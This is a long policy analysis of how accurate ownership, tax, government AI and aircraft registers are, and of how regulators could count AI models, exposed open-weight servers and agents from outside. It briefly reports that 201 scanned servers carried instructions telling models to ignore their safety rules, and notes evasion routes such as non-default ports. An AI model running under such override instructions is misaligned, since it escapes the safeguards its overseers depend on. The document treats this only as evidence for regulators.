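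FATF's rules require banks to ask more of riskier customers, and 116 surveyed scholars expected large differences between the companies. The banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 approaches. About 25% had answered an earlier, harmless enquiry, so caution probably doesn't explain most of the non-replies. Banks replied less often to companies from outside Australia and New Zealand, but when they replied, the company's home country rarely affected what they asked for. A demand for secrecy and the Pakistani link had the clearest effects, leading banks to turn more customers away but not to question the remaining ones more closely. The amount of business made no significant difference. The later published version, *Banking Bad* (2025), is milder and concludes that banks do register the risk attached to a country, though the effects are small.

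Findley and colleagues attribute this to the checklists that head offices write so that staff don't have to use their own judgment. A checklist handles most customers the same way, so if this explanation is right, telling cloud companies to be more careful with risky customers would achieve little. A fixed rule might work better, such as requiring a register number from every account that spends more than $10,000 a month, because staff could apply it without judging how risky a customer is.

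The rule would also have to specify whose identity matters. The researchers found that a bank asking for "your" passport might mean the passport of the employee who wrote the email, not the company owner's. Similarly, a model company that checks the identity of the engineer who opened an account may not know which business runs the agents.

### Two disclosure rules for property

In January 2016 the US Treasury ordered title insurers, which protect buyers against flaws in their ownership, to report who was behind companies that bought homes without a mortgage. The order left out purchases with a mortgage because banks already had to check borrowers. Only officials could see the reports. The order first covered homes above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and $3 million in Manhattan, and the Treasury later extended it to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

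Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, tested whether orders to disclose the owners of companies buying property with cash reduced those purchases between 2015 and 2019. They compared counties under an order with counties not yet under one, allowing for differences in house prices and the size of the local economy. As a check, they also tracked purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders couldn't affect. They found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies. They ran the analysis in 144 ways and got a statistically significant result in four, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. Buyers also didn't cluster just below the reporting thresholds, as they do below the $1 million at which New York's "mansion tax" starts, so they apparently didn't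 think disclosure was worth avoiding.

An earlier study had reported that these purchases fell by about 70%. Collin and colleagues traced that result to the buyer-type field in the sales database. The field was blank for 46% of corporate buyers, and blanks became more common from 2016. The earlier researchers dropped those records, so companies seemed to leave the market just as the orders began. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a developer, cloud company or app store changed how it filled in a form.

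Collin and colleagues blame poor implementation. Title insurers filed 23,659 reports in a period when at least 26,415 sales qualified, so coverage was no better than 89%. In the first three years the Treasury examined one of 29 insurers, and the orders gave the department no clear way to verify the names it received. By 2020 officials knew of no property seized because of a report. Another possible explanation is that few of the buyers were criminals, but 37% of the reports named someone a bank had already flagged for suspicious activity.

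Britain's register of foreign companies that own land, whose gaps the previous section covered, had more effect on buyers. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared property purchases by companies from 53 tax havens with those by companies from other foreign countries. The two groups had followed similar trends for two years before the government fast-tracked the law creating the register in February 2022. Afterwards, companies from the average haven bought 3.6 fewer properties a month than expected from the other group's trend. The total reduction in purchases was about £5.6 billion by the end of 2023, or £550 million without the five largest havens.

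Russia invaded Ukraine in the same month, and sanctions could have driven Russian buyers away regardless of the register. When the researchers removed the havens most popular with Russians one at a time, most of their measures stayed significant until they had removed at least ten. They found no consistent sign that buyers had switched to suspicious-looking British companies instead.

Existing owners mostly kept their property, and many filed without revealing much. Among companies that filed ownership information, 73% of those from tax havens named a person, compared with 66% of the others. After the researchers removed people who were probably stand-ins for the real owner, the figures fell to 42% and 65%. The method is crude because it treats anyone with an address in a tax haven as a stand-in, including people who really live in Jersey. Still, the register seems to have worked better on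 prospective buyers than on existing owners.

Collin and colleagues think the British rule worked better than the American one mainly because journalists and campaigners can read the register, though they acknowledge that they couldn't test this. A foreign company that doesn't register also can't obtain legal title to British land, whereas an American buyer got the house whether or not anyone filed a report. The comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of refusing title.

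Neither study measured whether declarations were true. A property register would become more accurate if fewer secretive buyers bought property, because the people most likely to lie would have nothing to register. An AI operator, by contrast, can stay off a register and keep running its agents unless a supplier cuts it off.

### Income that someone else reports

Tax provides the best evidence on declarations that someone else can contradict. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates how much income people misreport, using random audits and an allowance for what auditors miss. Its projections for the 2022 tax year put the net misreported share at:

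| Who else reports the income | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, which also withholds the tax | Wages | 1% |
| A bank or other payer, nearly in full | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Someone else, in part | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or no reporting | Sole traders' profits, rents | 55% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points. Of these, 49 are the difference between income that almost nobody but the taxpayer reports and income that a payer reports nearly in full. Withholding, where the employer takes the tax out of wages before paying the worker, accounts for the other five.

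This comparison is observational, and sole traders differ from employees in ways other than outside reporting. They have expenses to deduct, they may keep worse records, and some may choose self-employment because it makes income easier to hide. But there are clear reasons why outside reports would help. The IRS can match each tax return against the employer's figures by computer, so it is very likely to catch a false wage. Employers also have little reason to help workers hide wages, because they deduct wages from their own taxable profits.

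Incorporation services are third parties too, and many of them did a poor job of checking their customers. Those customers pay them and can go elsewhere if the questions become a nuisance. An employer, by contrast, keeps payroll records whether or not the tax authorities ask for them. So a regulator that wants outside evidence about AI should start with the invoices and usage records that companies already keep, before asking those companies to investigate anyone.

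### What outsiders could report about AI

Several kinds of business already hold such records, though none of them sees everything.

| Third party | What it could report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The names of customers who rent enough chips to train a large model | What the chips computed, and training in a developer's own data centre |
| Model company | Its resellers and heaviest users, and fine-tuned copies that it hosts | Its customers' customers, and anyone running an open-weight model |
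| Payment firm | Businesses that sell access to models or agents | Free services, and agents run for internal use |
| App store | The publisher of each AI app and the dates of new versions | Services on the web, and which model an app calls |
| Website that hosts open-weight models | Who uploaded a fine-tuned copy, and which model they say it came from | Who runs the copy after downloading it |

Cloud companies would be most useful for finding frontier developers. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, achieves 35% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, New York's threshold, would take about 79 million chip-hours and cost nearly $160 million. No cloud company could overlook a run that size, which would occupy 10,000 chips for eleven months. If Alder, the frontier developer in the example, declared a much smaller run, the regulator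 could compare its figure with the invoices. If a developer split the run among several clouds, the regulator would have to add up their reports, which again requires a shared identifier for each customer.

Fine-tuning is much harder to spot this way. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^21 operations would take about 800 chip-hours and cost $1,600. A cloud company has thousands of customers who spend that much, and its invoices don't show which of them are fine-tuning. When a customer fine-tunes on the model company's servers, the model company would be better placed to report it, because it stores and runs the fine-tuned copy and could list it as easily as one of its own models.

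For agents, the most a supplier could realistically report is the business behind each large account. Dogwood, the start-up that runs agents for small shops, would give its register number when it opened an account with Birch, the cloud company. Each month, Birch would send the regulator a list of its customers' register numbers and the models each customer had used. When Dogwood changed suppliers, the next list would show it, even if Dogwood never updated its own entry. For start-ups that change suppliers every month, monthly reports would raise the share of correct supplier entries from the 17% calculated earlier to 63%, and weekly reports would raise it to 88%.

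If Dogwood bought through Cedar, the reseller, Birch's list would show only Cedar unless Birch made resellers pass on their large customers' register numbers. The shell company experiment suggests that some resellers wouldn't do so, so the regulator should send them test customers, as it would with the cloud companies. Known failures of customer checks at AI and cloud companies, which a later section covers, are another reason to test resellers.

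Any reporting threshold would tempt people to stay just below it. If accounts began to cluster at $9,900 a month under a $10,000 threshold, the regulator would know that operators were dodging the rule and that they took it seriously. If accounts didn't cluster, the regulator should check whether companies were filing reports at all before concluding that everyone was honest.

Birch could also refuse service, which corresponds to withholding in the tax system or refusing title in the British one. It would keep an account closed until the register number matched a live entry in the customer's name. This would give an honest operator a strong reason to file and let a regulator punish a dishonest one without a court case, but it wouldn't prove the entry true. If typing errors caused mismatches for 1% of 20,000 legitimate businesses, 200 firms would lose their service. A warning and a few weeks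 to correct the entry would prevent most of these losses.

Publishing a short list of developers makes more sense than publishing suppliers' reports, because a list of who buys what from Birch would reveal trade secrets. The suppliers' reports would have to stay confidential, like those of the American title insurers, so their value would depend on whether officials compared them with the register.

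### Activity that leaves no invoice

Elm runs a fine-tuned open-weight model in its basement, so the regulator would have only Elm's own declaration, as a tax authority does with a sole trader who takes cash. In the tax figures, this is the least reliable kind of evidence.

Elm's declaration might still be better than we would expect from the 55% figure. A sole trader saves money by hiding income, while a harmless operator gains little from hiding its agents beyond avoiding paperwork. Operators who expect trouble have more to gain. No study has measured how often AI operators of either kind would lie, and the incorporation experiment doesn't help, because it tested whether firms asked for documents, not whether customers supplied genuine ones.

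Tax auditors can also check a sole trader's declaration against evidence such as bank statements, receipts and the size of the trader's house. An inspector who visited Elm could look at its machines, but they might not show how many agents had run there last month. Without a way to establish the true number, a regulator could not produce an estimate like the IRS's and would not know what share of private agents it was missing.

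## Audits of asset and software inventories

A government has advantages in listing its own AI that a regulator of private firms lacks. It can read the contracts, order staff to report and interview the people who run each system, and few of those people have much reason to hide anything. The mistakes in its list therefore give a rough idea of how much goes wrong through ignorance and carelessness, even without deliberate deception.

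### US agencies' lists of their own AI

An executive order of December 2020 told US civilian agencies to list the tasks they use AI for ("use cases"), such as counting seabirds in drone photographs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2023), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared 23 agencies' lists for fiscal year 2022 with the instructions those agencies had received. Twenty agencies had reported 1,241 uses and three had reported none. Only five of the twenty gave complete information for every use, and together they listed 19 uses, 1.5% of the total.

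Many entries did not belong in the inventories. The order excluded research and development, but nine agencies listed 277 research projects, 22% of all entries. The State Department later removed 15 of its 71 entries because they weren't AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" where the form asked what stage a project had reached, and said that none of the options fitted. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions.

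Audits that compare entries with instructions can't find a use that nobody entered. The Small Business Administration was one of the three agencies that reported no AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small-business programmes, found that the agency had several AI uses before 2025 but didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026. Officials couldn't say why, citing missing documents and staff turnover.

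GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, checked the agency's AI inventory for missing entries as well as faulty ones. The auditors tested whether staff had completed the required fields and whether the dates agreed, then read documents and interviewed officials about AI that might be absent. In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 active uses. The auditors found problems in 62 entries, equal to 49% of the active ones, or 42% if the 23 retired and paused entries are included. Many of the problems, such as not stating a project's expected benefit, would matter little to a regulator. But nearly 10% of entries omitted whether the system was active or what stage it had reached.

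Late listing was a bigger problem. The IRS published its first list, of ten AI uses, in August 2022. Another 43 had begun by then but weren't listed until 2023 or later, so the first list covered at most 10 of 53 uses, or 19%. One tool, which looks for IRS insiders who might be a threat, began in November 2022 but wasn't listed until June 2025. Changing rules explain some of the delay. For example, the government's instructions counted every regression model (a basic statistical method) as AI in 2023 but not in 2024.

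IRS staff had particular trouble tracking AI from outside suppliers. The officials responsible for ID.me, a contractor that checks taxpayers' identities, didn't know that its service used AI. Criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries knew the agency had a process for overseeing AI but didn't realise it applied to their contracts. The IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI. It could search them for keywords, but might miss some AI because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology.

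The same thing would happen further down the chain from Alder, the hypothetical frontier developer. A shop might pay Dogwood, the start-up that runs agents, to chase late payments without knowing that software writes the messages. If the law required Dogwood's clients to report their use of AI, many would unknowingly fail to comply.

Agencies can fix this kind of gap in their knowledge. GAO reported in 2021 that most federal agencies using facial recognition for law enforcement didn't track their use of systems owned by others. It recommended that 13 of them start, and ten had done so by November 2023.

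Ignorance doesn't explain all the omissions. The IRS's investigators said they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. At the Department of Homeland Security, the inspector general found 66 uses missing from mandatory reporting, including the immigration service's facial recognition, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that these uses were on an internal list, and that the department had no formal justification for leaving them out of the public one. Police and security uses may be the most likely to go missing, even when a government is listing its own systems.

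Repeated audits do seem to have improved the DHS inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that one of the two cybersecurity entries it examined wasn't AI, and that the department did not verify its entries. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the inspector general found 13 uses that staff had documented at least a year late. In March 2024 the department offered a newer inventory as proof of progress, but GAO still found gaps. EconoTimes reports that by February 2026 GAO was satisfied that the inventory contained the required information, though it still included little about how well the immigration tools worked.

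Checking inventory entries takes staff, and the IRS suspended its reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. Officials said they would rather have an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than no entry. That preference also makes sense for a regulator, which can ask the contact for the missing details.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed over an entry that combined a code translation tool with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO wanted two entries because the tools work independently, and the IRS wanted one because programmers use them in the same job. As with the versions of OpenAI's models, nobody can calculate coverage until someone decides what counts as one entry.

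### When the rules change the total

In April 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which compiles the federal lists, published a 2025 total of 3,611 AI uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a much smaller rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Most likely, some agencies filed their 2024 lists late and the two outlets used totals from different dates.

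NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, according to FedScoop's figures. It listed 390 uses in fiscal year 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's actual use of AI hadn't changed much, and that the latest list included research projects it had previously left out. The totals alone would suggest that NASA's use had collapsed and then recovered. An AI register would have the same problem if lawmakers changed a computing threshold or redefined "agent", and officials would have to recalculate earlier years before claiming any growth.

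Individual systems are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that some agencies' entries have no permanent identifier, so its researchers matched entries by agency and name. They could match just over 1,000, about half of the 2024 list. The rest may have ended, been renamed or been merged into other entries. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

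The totals exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, defence officials put their department's AI uses at 378. The definitions may differ, but a count lower than NASA's seems implausible. GAO noted in 2022 that the department had no high-level plan for making its inventory complete.

Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, told a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in August 2026 that the government had no unified identity system across agencies for software that acts on its own, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Intelligence agencies had been moving towards giving each user and device as little access as possible, but an agent may need broad access to finish its work. Cossa wants agents to have something like a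 digital birth certificate, and his office planned to start testing an identity service that autumn. Intelligence agencies own their networks and can disconnect anything they don't recognise. If they are only at the testing stage, a civilian regulator without that control is unlikely to have a working identity system sooner.

### Britain's register of algorithmic tools

In November 2021 Britain published a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use, and in 2024 it made the form compulsory for central government. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of which had appeared in the previous 12 months. The register therefore held only six records after its first two and a half years.

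The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, published *Use of AI in Government* in March 2025. The government's register of algorithmic tools had 33 entries, according to CADE's *UK government's AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*, while the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts, according to Computer Weekly. These figures don't give a coverage rate, because a contract isn't the same as a tool and many tools fall outside the registration rules. But the gap was large enough for the committee to complain of "slow progress", according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

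The register had 125 records by April 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified as of that March, and did so. The fixed list and deadline probably helped more than the general duty had. But the promise excluded public bodies attached to departments, and a tool that a department hadn't identified couldn't count as late. A regulator using the same approach could report complete compliance while its inventory was missing many systems.

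Ministers' answers to Parliament did little to help anyone count the government's AI systems. In November 2025 the minister responsible, Ian Murray, said that "over 36" records existed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). This was true but imprecise, since the official blog had counted 59 six months earlier. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, Murray pointed to the same standard, which covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026).

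Under a similar duty in Australia, many government bodies must publish a statement about their use of AI. A team led from the University of Sydney searched for these statements as an ordinary citizen might, then worked through official lists of agencies, and collected 110. ADM+S, a research centre, reports that the team found none for another 30 bodies that might fall under the policy, although the agency in charge considers those bodies exempt. If the policy does cover all 30, about a fifth of the required statements were missing.

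### Aircraft, chemicals and domain names

Some older registers have been cleaned up. American aircraft owners used to register an aircraft once, for five dollars, and the registration never expired. They had to report when they sold or scrapped the aircraft or changed address, but many didn't. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that about a third of its 357,000 records were inaccurate. The estimate seems reasonable, since Flying magazine had earlier reported an FAA figure of 104,000 possibly invalid registrations out of 343,000.

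From October 2010 the FAA made aircraft registrations expire after three years unless the owner renewed them, and it set rules for cancelling the registration numbers of aircraft that were no longer registered. Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* reports that the register fell from 359,942 aircraft on the day before re-registration began to 342,937 in December 2012. The magazine expected a total fall of more than 50,000, or about 15%, once the FAA had processed every expired registration.

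A third of the original register would be about 119,000 records, so the deletions account for fewer than half of the bad ones. Owners presumably corrected some of the others when they renewed, but the FAA couldn't be sure. AINonline's *DOT IG* (2013) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the agency didn't compare renewals with its original records. The auditors also found incomplete registrations for about 5,600 aircraft, 54% of those that trusts held for foreign owners. Renewal had removed many outdated entries but did little to check the rest, and trusts were as much of a problem here as on the ownership registers.

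The US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of industrial chemicals dates from the late 1970s, and the agency rarely removed anything from it. A 2016 law required companies to confirm which substances they had made or imported in the previous ten years. In 2019 the agency announced that companies had confirmed about 40,700 of some 86,200 substances, or 47%. More than half of the entries were for substances not then on the American market, though all may have been accurate when added. The agency kept the unconfirmed substances on the list and marked them inactive, which preserved the history.

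The measured error rate in records of who registered each internet domain name depends heavily on how auditors check them. In 2005, congressional auditors searched a random sample for obviously false details, such as a telephone number consisting entirely of nines, and estimated that about 5% of names had some. In 2010, researchers working for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, checked whether post could reach the address, whether the named person had a connection to it, and whether that person confirmed having registered the name. Only about 23% of the records passed every test, and about twice as many passed a slightly looser version. An AI regulator that looked only for blank or absurd entries could easily report a much lower error rate than stricter checks would find.

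The 2005 auditors also reported 45 faulty records through the official complaints channel, and a month later 33 were unchanged.

### How fast entries go out of date

Suppose a register lists 1,000 firms and requires them to renew every two years. Each year the details of 10% of the firms change, and nobody reports it. After one year 100 entries are wrong. In the second year 10% of the other 900 become wrong, so 190 entries, or 19%, are wrong just before renewal. Renewal then corrects them all. On average over the two years, about 10% of entries are wrong, and if firms renew on different dates, about that share is wrong on any given day.

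| Time between renewals | Wrong just before renewal | Wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 5% |
| 2 years | 19% | 10% |
| 3 years | 27% | 14% |
| 7 years | 52% | 29% |

The last two rows match a real policy change, in which the FAA (2022) lengthened aircraft registrations from three years to seven. If a tenth of the records went out of date each year and no owner reported the changes, the longer period would double the average share of wrong entries. The real effect is probably smaller, since some owners report changes and the FAA can demand new forms early when it decides that an owner's details are wrong. Without any renewal, even if only 2% of entries went wrong each year, a third would be wrong after 20 years.

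For a list of developers, 10% a year is a tolerable rate, and officials could reduce the error by requiring more frequent renewals, which would mean an extra form or two for each firm. More frequent renewals don't work for agents. Suppose that Dogwood starts 5,000 agents a day and each runs for ten minutes, so that about 35 are running at any moment. Once a month, Dogwood files a complete and accurate list of the agents it is running. Ten minutes later, every entry is out of date. The list also includes only about 0.02% of the roughly 150,000 agents Dogwood ran that month.

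Filing more often would help only at an impractical pace. To include every agent at least once, Dogwood would have to file every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. To keep 90% of the entries accurate on average, it would have to file every two minutes, or 720 times a day, which would amount to sending the regulator a live feed of its operations.

This is another reason to register the company and rely on its logs to track individual agents. A log entry recording that an agent worked for a certain client from 10:02 to 10:12 never goes out of date, because it describes the past. Entries can still be false or missing, so the regulator would need rules on how long companies keep logs and a way to check them for errors and gaps.

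### Finding what nobody declared

Renewal doesn't reveal anything that was never listed, so computer security staff scan for it. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian agencies to scan their networks automatically for connected devices at least every seven days, starting in April 2023. By comparing each scan with its inventory, an agency can find devices that nobody declared, as well as listed devices that are probably gone or switched off. There seems to be no public figure for how many unknown devices agencies found under the order, so its effect on accuracy is hard to judge.

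Even a weekly scan misses most devices and agents that are online only briefly. A laptop connected for one day has about a one in seven chance of being online during a brief weekly scan, and an agent that runs for ten minutes has about a one in 1,000 chance. To catch short-lived agents, an organisation would have to record connections continuously, for example by logging every request its computers send to a model company.

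That would show which staff use which supplier, and would probably uncover much of the undeclared AI inside an agency. It wouldn't have uncovered ID.me's, because a contractor's software runs on its own machines. To find contractors' AI, an agency has to search its contracts or ask its suppliers. An IRS official who tried keyword searches on contract documents thought they were feasible.

A regulator can't scan private networks the way an agency can scan its own. It could require large operators to scan their networks and report what they find, which would help with honest firms that have lost track of their agents. For everyone else, the regulator would have to rely on what is visible from the public internet.

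### A reason to keep the entry alive

The clean-ups of the aircraft and chemical registers both combined renewal with a penalty for not responding. An owner who lets a registration lapse can't legally fly the aircraft, and a company has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it makes or imports an inactive chemical again. Anyone still using the aircraft or selling the chemical therefore had a good reason to respond, and officials could reasonably treat silence as a sign that the entry was obsolete. Neither clean-up tested renewal without a penalty, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

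A domain name holder who doesn't pay to renew loses the name, and by the time of the 2010 study registrars also had to remind holders every year to check their details. The records were still poor, because a holder who paid kept the name whether or not the address was real. Renewal kept the list of names current but did little to keep the holders' details accurate. An AI register that renewed entries on payment of a fee would probably have the same problem.

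Penalties can also distort entries. In April 2026 US agencies had to bring their high-impact uses of AI into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. By then agencies had put 110 uses into a new category for systems that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Many of these decisions may be correct, but the agencies made them themselves, and the high-impact label would have meant more work for them.

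For firms like Dogwood, it would be safer to base the penalty on the lack of a live entry than on the risk category the firm chooses. If model suppliers served only customers with a live register number, Dogwood's number could expire each year unless someone at the company confirmed its details. Firms that had closed would drop off the list within a year, and firms still running agents would quickly notice if they had forgotten to renew. To avoid the domain-name problem, the regulator would also have to check a sample of the confirmed details each year by writing to the addresses and seeing who replies.

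## Counting deployed models and agents from outside

Several groups have tried to count AI systems without asking the people who run them, using developers' announcements, scans of the public internet, product documentation and website traffic. A regulator could use such counts to find operators that never filed and to estimate how many more there are.

### Models above the legal thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has listed the publicly known models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its staff checked recent releases from developers with enough chips for such a run, the top scorers on public tests, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. The list runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 models from 12 developers. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models fall below the threshold but can't rule out that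 they exceed it.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. If a developer has disclosed the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, the estimate is simple arithmetic. Otherwise, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, based on the scores of models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold, but the method put it over the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25. Only nine of the 33 entries have a "high-precision" estimate, and ten are "speculative". In Epoch AI's wider database, a "speculative" figure could be 30 times too high or too low.

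Estimating a model's training compute from its scores becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because newer models can reach the same score with less compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders still can't tell which models were below that figure. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

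This makes New York's threshold of 10^26 hard to check from outside. Of the entries on Epoch AI's list with a figure, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded it, and the range for Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. If other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic, the real number may be near the bottom of that range. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and said it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

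There is little official material to compare with Epoch AI's list. New York's list will include developers, not models, and the European Commission has not yet published the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires. In August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 providers, compared with the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, but the AI Office's rules also cover much smaller models. China's register held 346 filed services in March 2025, and Epoch AI knew of 324 models above 10^23 operations worldwide two months later. The two numbers can't be used to check each other, because China's register counts services and has no computing threshold. Outside lists also become less complete as models get smaller. Only 156 of the 324 models were prominent enough for Epoch AI's main dataset.

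An outside list also can't include models that a developer has never announced. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. It included an internal model, as Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a similar chart in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that chart had three points for unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last scored well above Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model. Within two weeks, two developers had voluntarily revealed four models that were missing from every public list. The charts don't show what anyone was using the models for.

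### Open servers running downloaded models

Scanning the internet can reveal some of the people who download open-weight models. Ollama is a free program for running such models on one's own computer. By default, it answers only requests from the same machine. Some owners change this setting without adding a password or firewall, which lets anyone on the internet use the model. A scanner finds these servers by contacting internet addresses one after another and noting which ones reply the way Ollama does.

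The largest search, described in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS, the research team of a security company, worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that just over 30% of the servers were in China, with the United States, Germany, France, South Korea and India among the next largest locations.

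Other searches for the same program have produced very different counts. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a search that the security team Cisco Talos had run seven months earlier on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The count rose from 1,139 to more than 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the EU, though part of the rise probably came from improvements to Shodan. In its undated study *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 servers and sent each of them two test questions.

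| Servers | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| 1,139 | Ollama servers in Shodan, September 2025 |
| More than 25,000 | The same search in April 2026 (insecurestack) |
| 10,600 | Servers found by checking every port, not just Ollama's usual one (Censys) |
| 1,500 | Those of the 10,600 that answered a test question |
| 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days (SentinelLABS) |
| 23,000 | Those of the 175,108 that accounted for most of the sightings |

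More than a quarter of the servers in the Censys study were not on Ollama's default port (a port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections). An operator could avoid a scan that checks only the default port by changing the port number.

The counts of 175,108 and 23,000 differ mostly because many servers did not keep appearing over time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once. Some of these may be the same computer counted again, since home internet connections often change address. A regulator that copied all 175,108 into a register would mostly be listing machines that had been switched off, closed or moved.

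Elm, the firm in the example that runs a fine-tuned model in its basement, would probably not appear in any of these counts, because Ollama's default setting keeps its server hidden from scans. Nobody knows what share of owners open their servers to the internet. If one in ten does, the 175,108 open servers imply about 1.75 million installations, and if one in a hundred does, about 17.5 million. The scans also miss models run with other programs.

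Finding a server doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method. More than half were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, including home connections, so a regulator would have to ask the provider for the customer's name. With 175,108 addresses in 130 countries, this is practical for individual investigations but not for a full inventory.

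About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call other software, which agents need to do. This is the closest these scans come to counting agents, but it is a rough measure because a server that can support an agent may only be used to answer questions. Most of the models were also small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the trillion at which McKernon and colleagues would require registration.

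### Copies and fine-tuned versions

The SentinelLABS scan is also the best evidence on how many copies of open-weight models people are running. By late 2025, it found an average of four models each time it observed a server. The 23,000 servers it saw most consistently accounted for about three-quarters of those observations, so their average was probably about the same, which implies about 90,000 copies on those servers. The worldwide total must be far higher, because this estimate leaves out every machine that isn't open to the internet.

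The copies come from few developers. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, and the order was the same whether the researchers counted servers, sightings or days online. An official who wanted to warn users about a dangerous flaw could therefore start with a handful of developers, but those developers have no list of users.

There seems to be no count of fine-tuned versions. Epoch AI treats a model and everything made from it by further training as one model, partly because the variants are so hard to track. Someone could count the versions on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from, but that would miss any version that never leaves its maker's computer. In the scan, 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound, since it could read only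 the instructions that servers returned. Instructions are also easier to change than the model itself, so the number is weak evidence of how common fine-tuning is. The researchers relied on what each server reported about its models, and checking whether a model matches its label requires the technical tests covered in the next section.

### What agent developers disclose

The most careful outside list of agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. They used AI-assisted searches to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that were available at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to carry out several steps by itself, be open to the public, work without programming and handle general tasks. It also needed many users or a prominent or valuable developer. These rules exclude companies' in-house agents, specialist agents such as legal ones, and nearly everything from small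 firms. Dogwood, the start-up that runs agents for small shops, would not be on the list. A commercial directory used as a cross-check for the index has more than 600 products.

Researchers looked for 45 facts about each of 30 products and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. They could identify where every developer was incorporated (21 in the United States, five in China and four elsewhere), but 135 of the 240 entries on safety were blank. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied in any form, and only four replies had substance. A regulator that can fine companies for not replying should get a better response.

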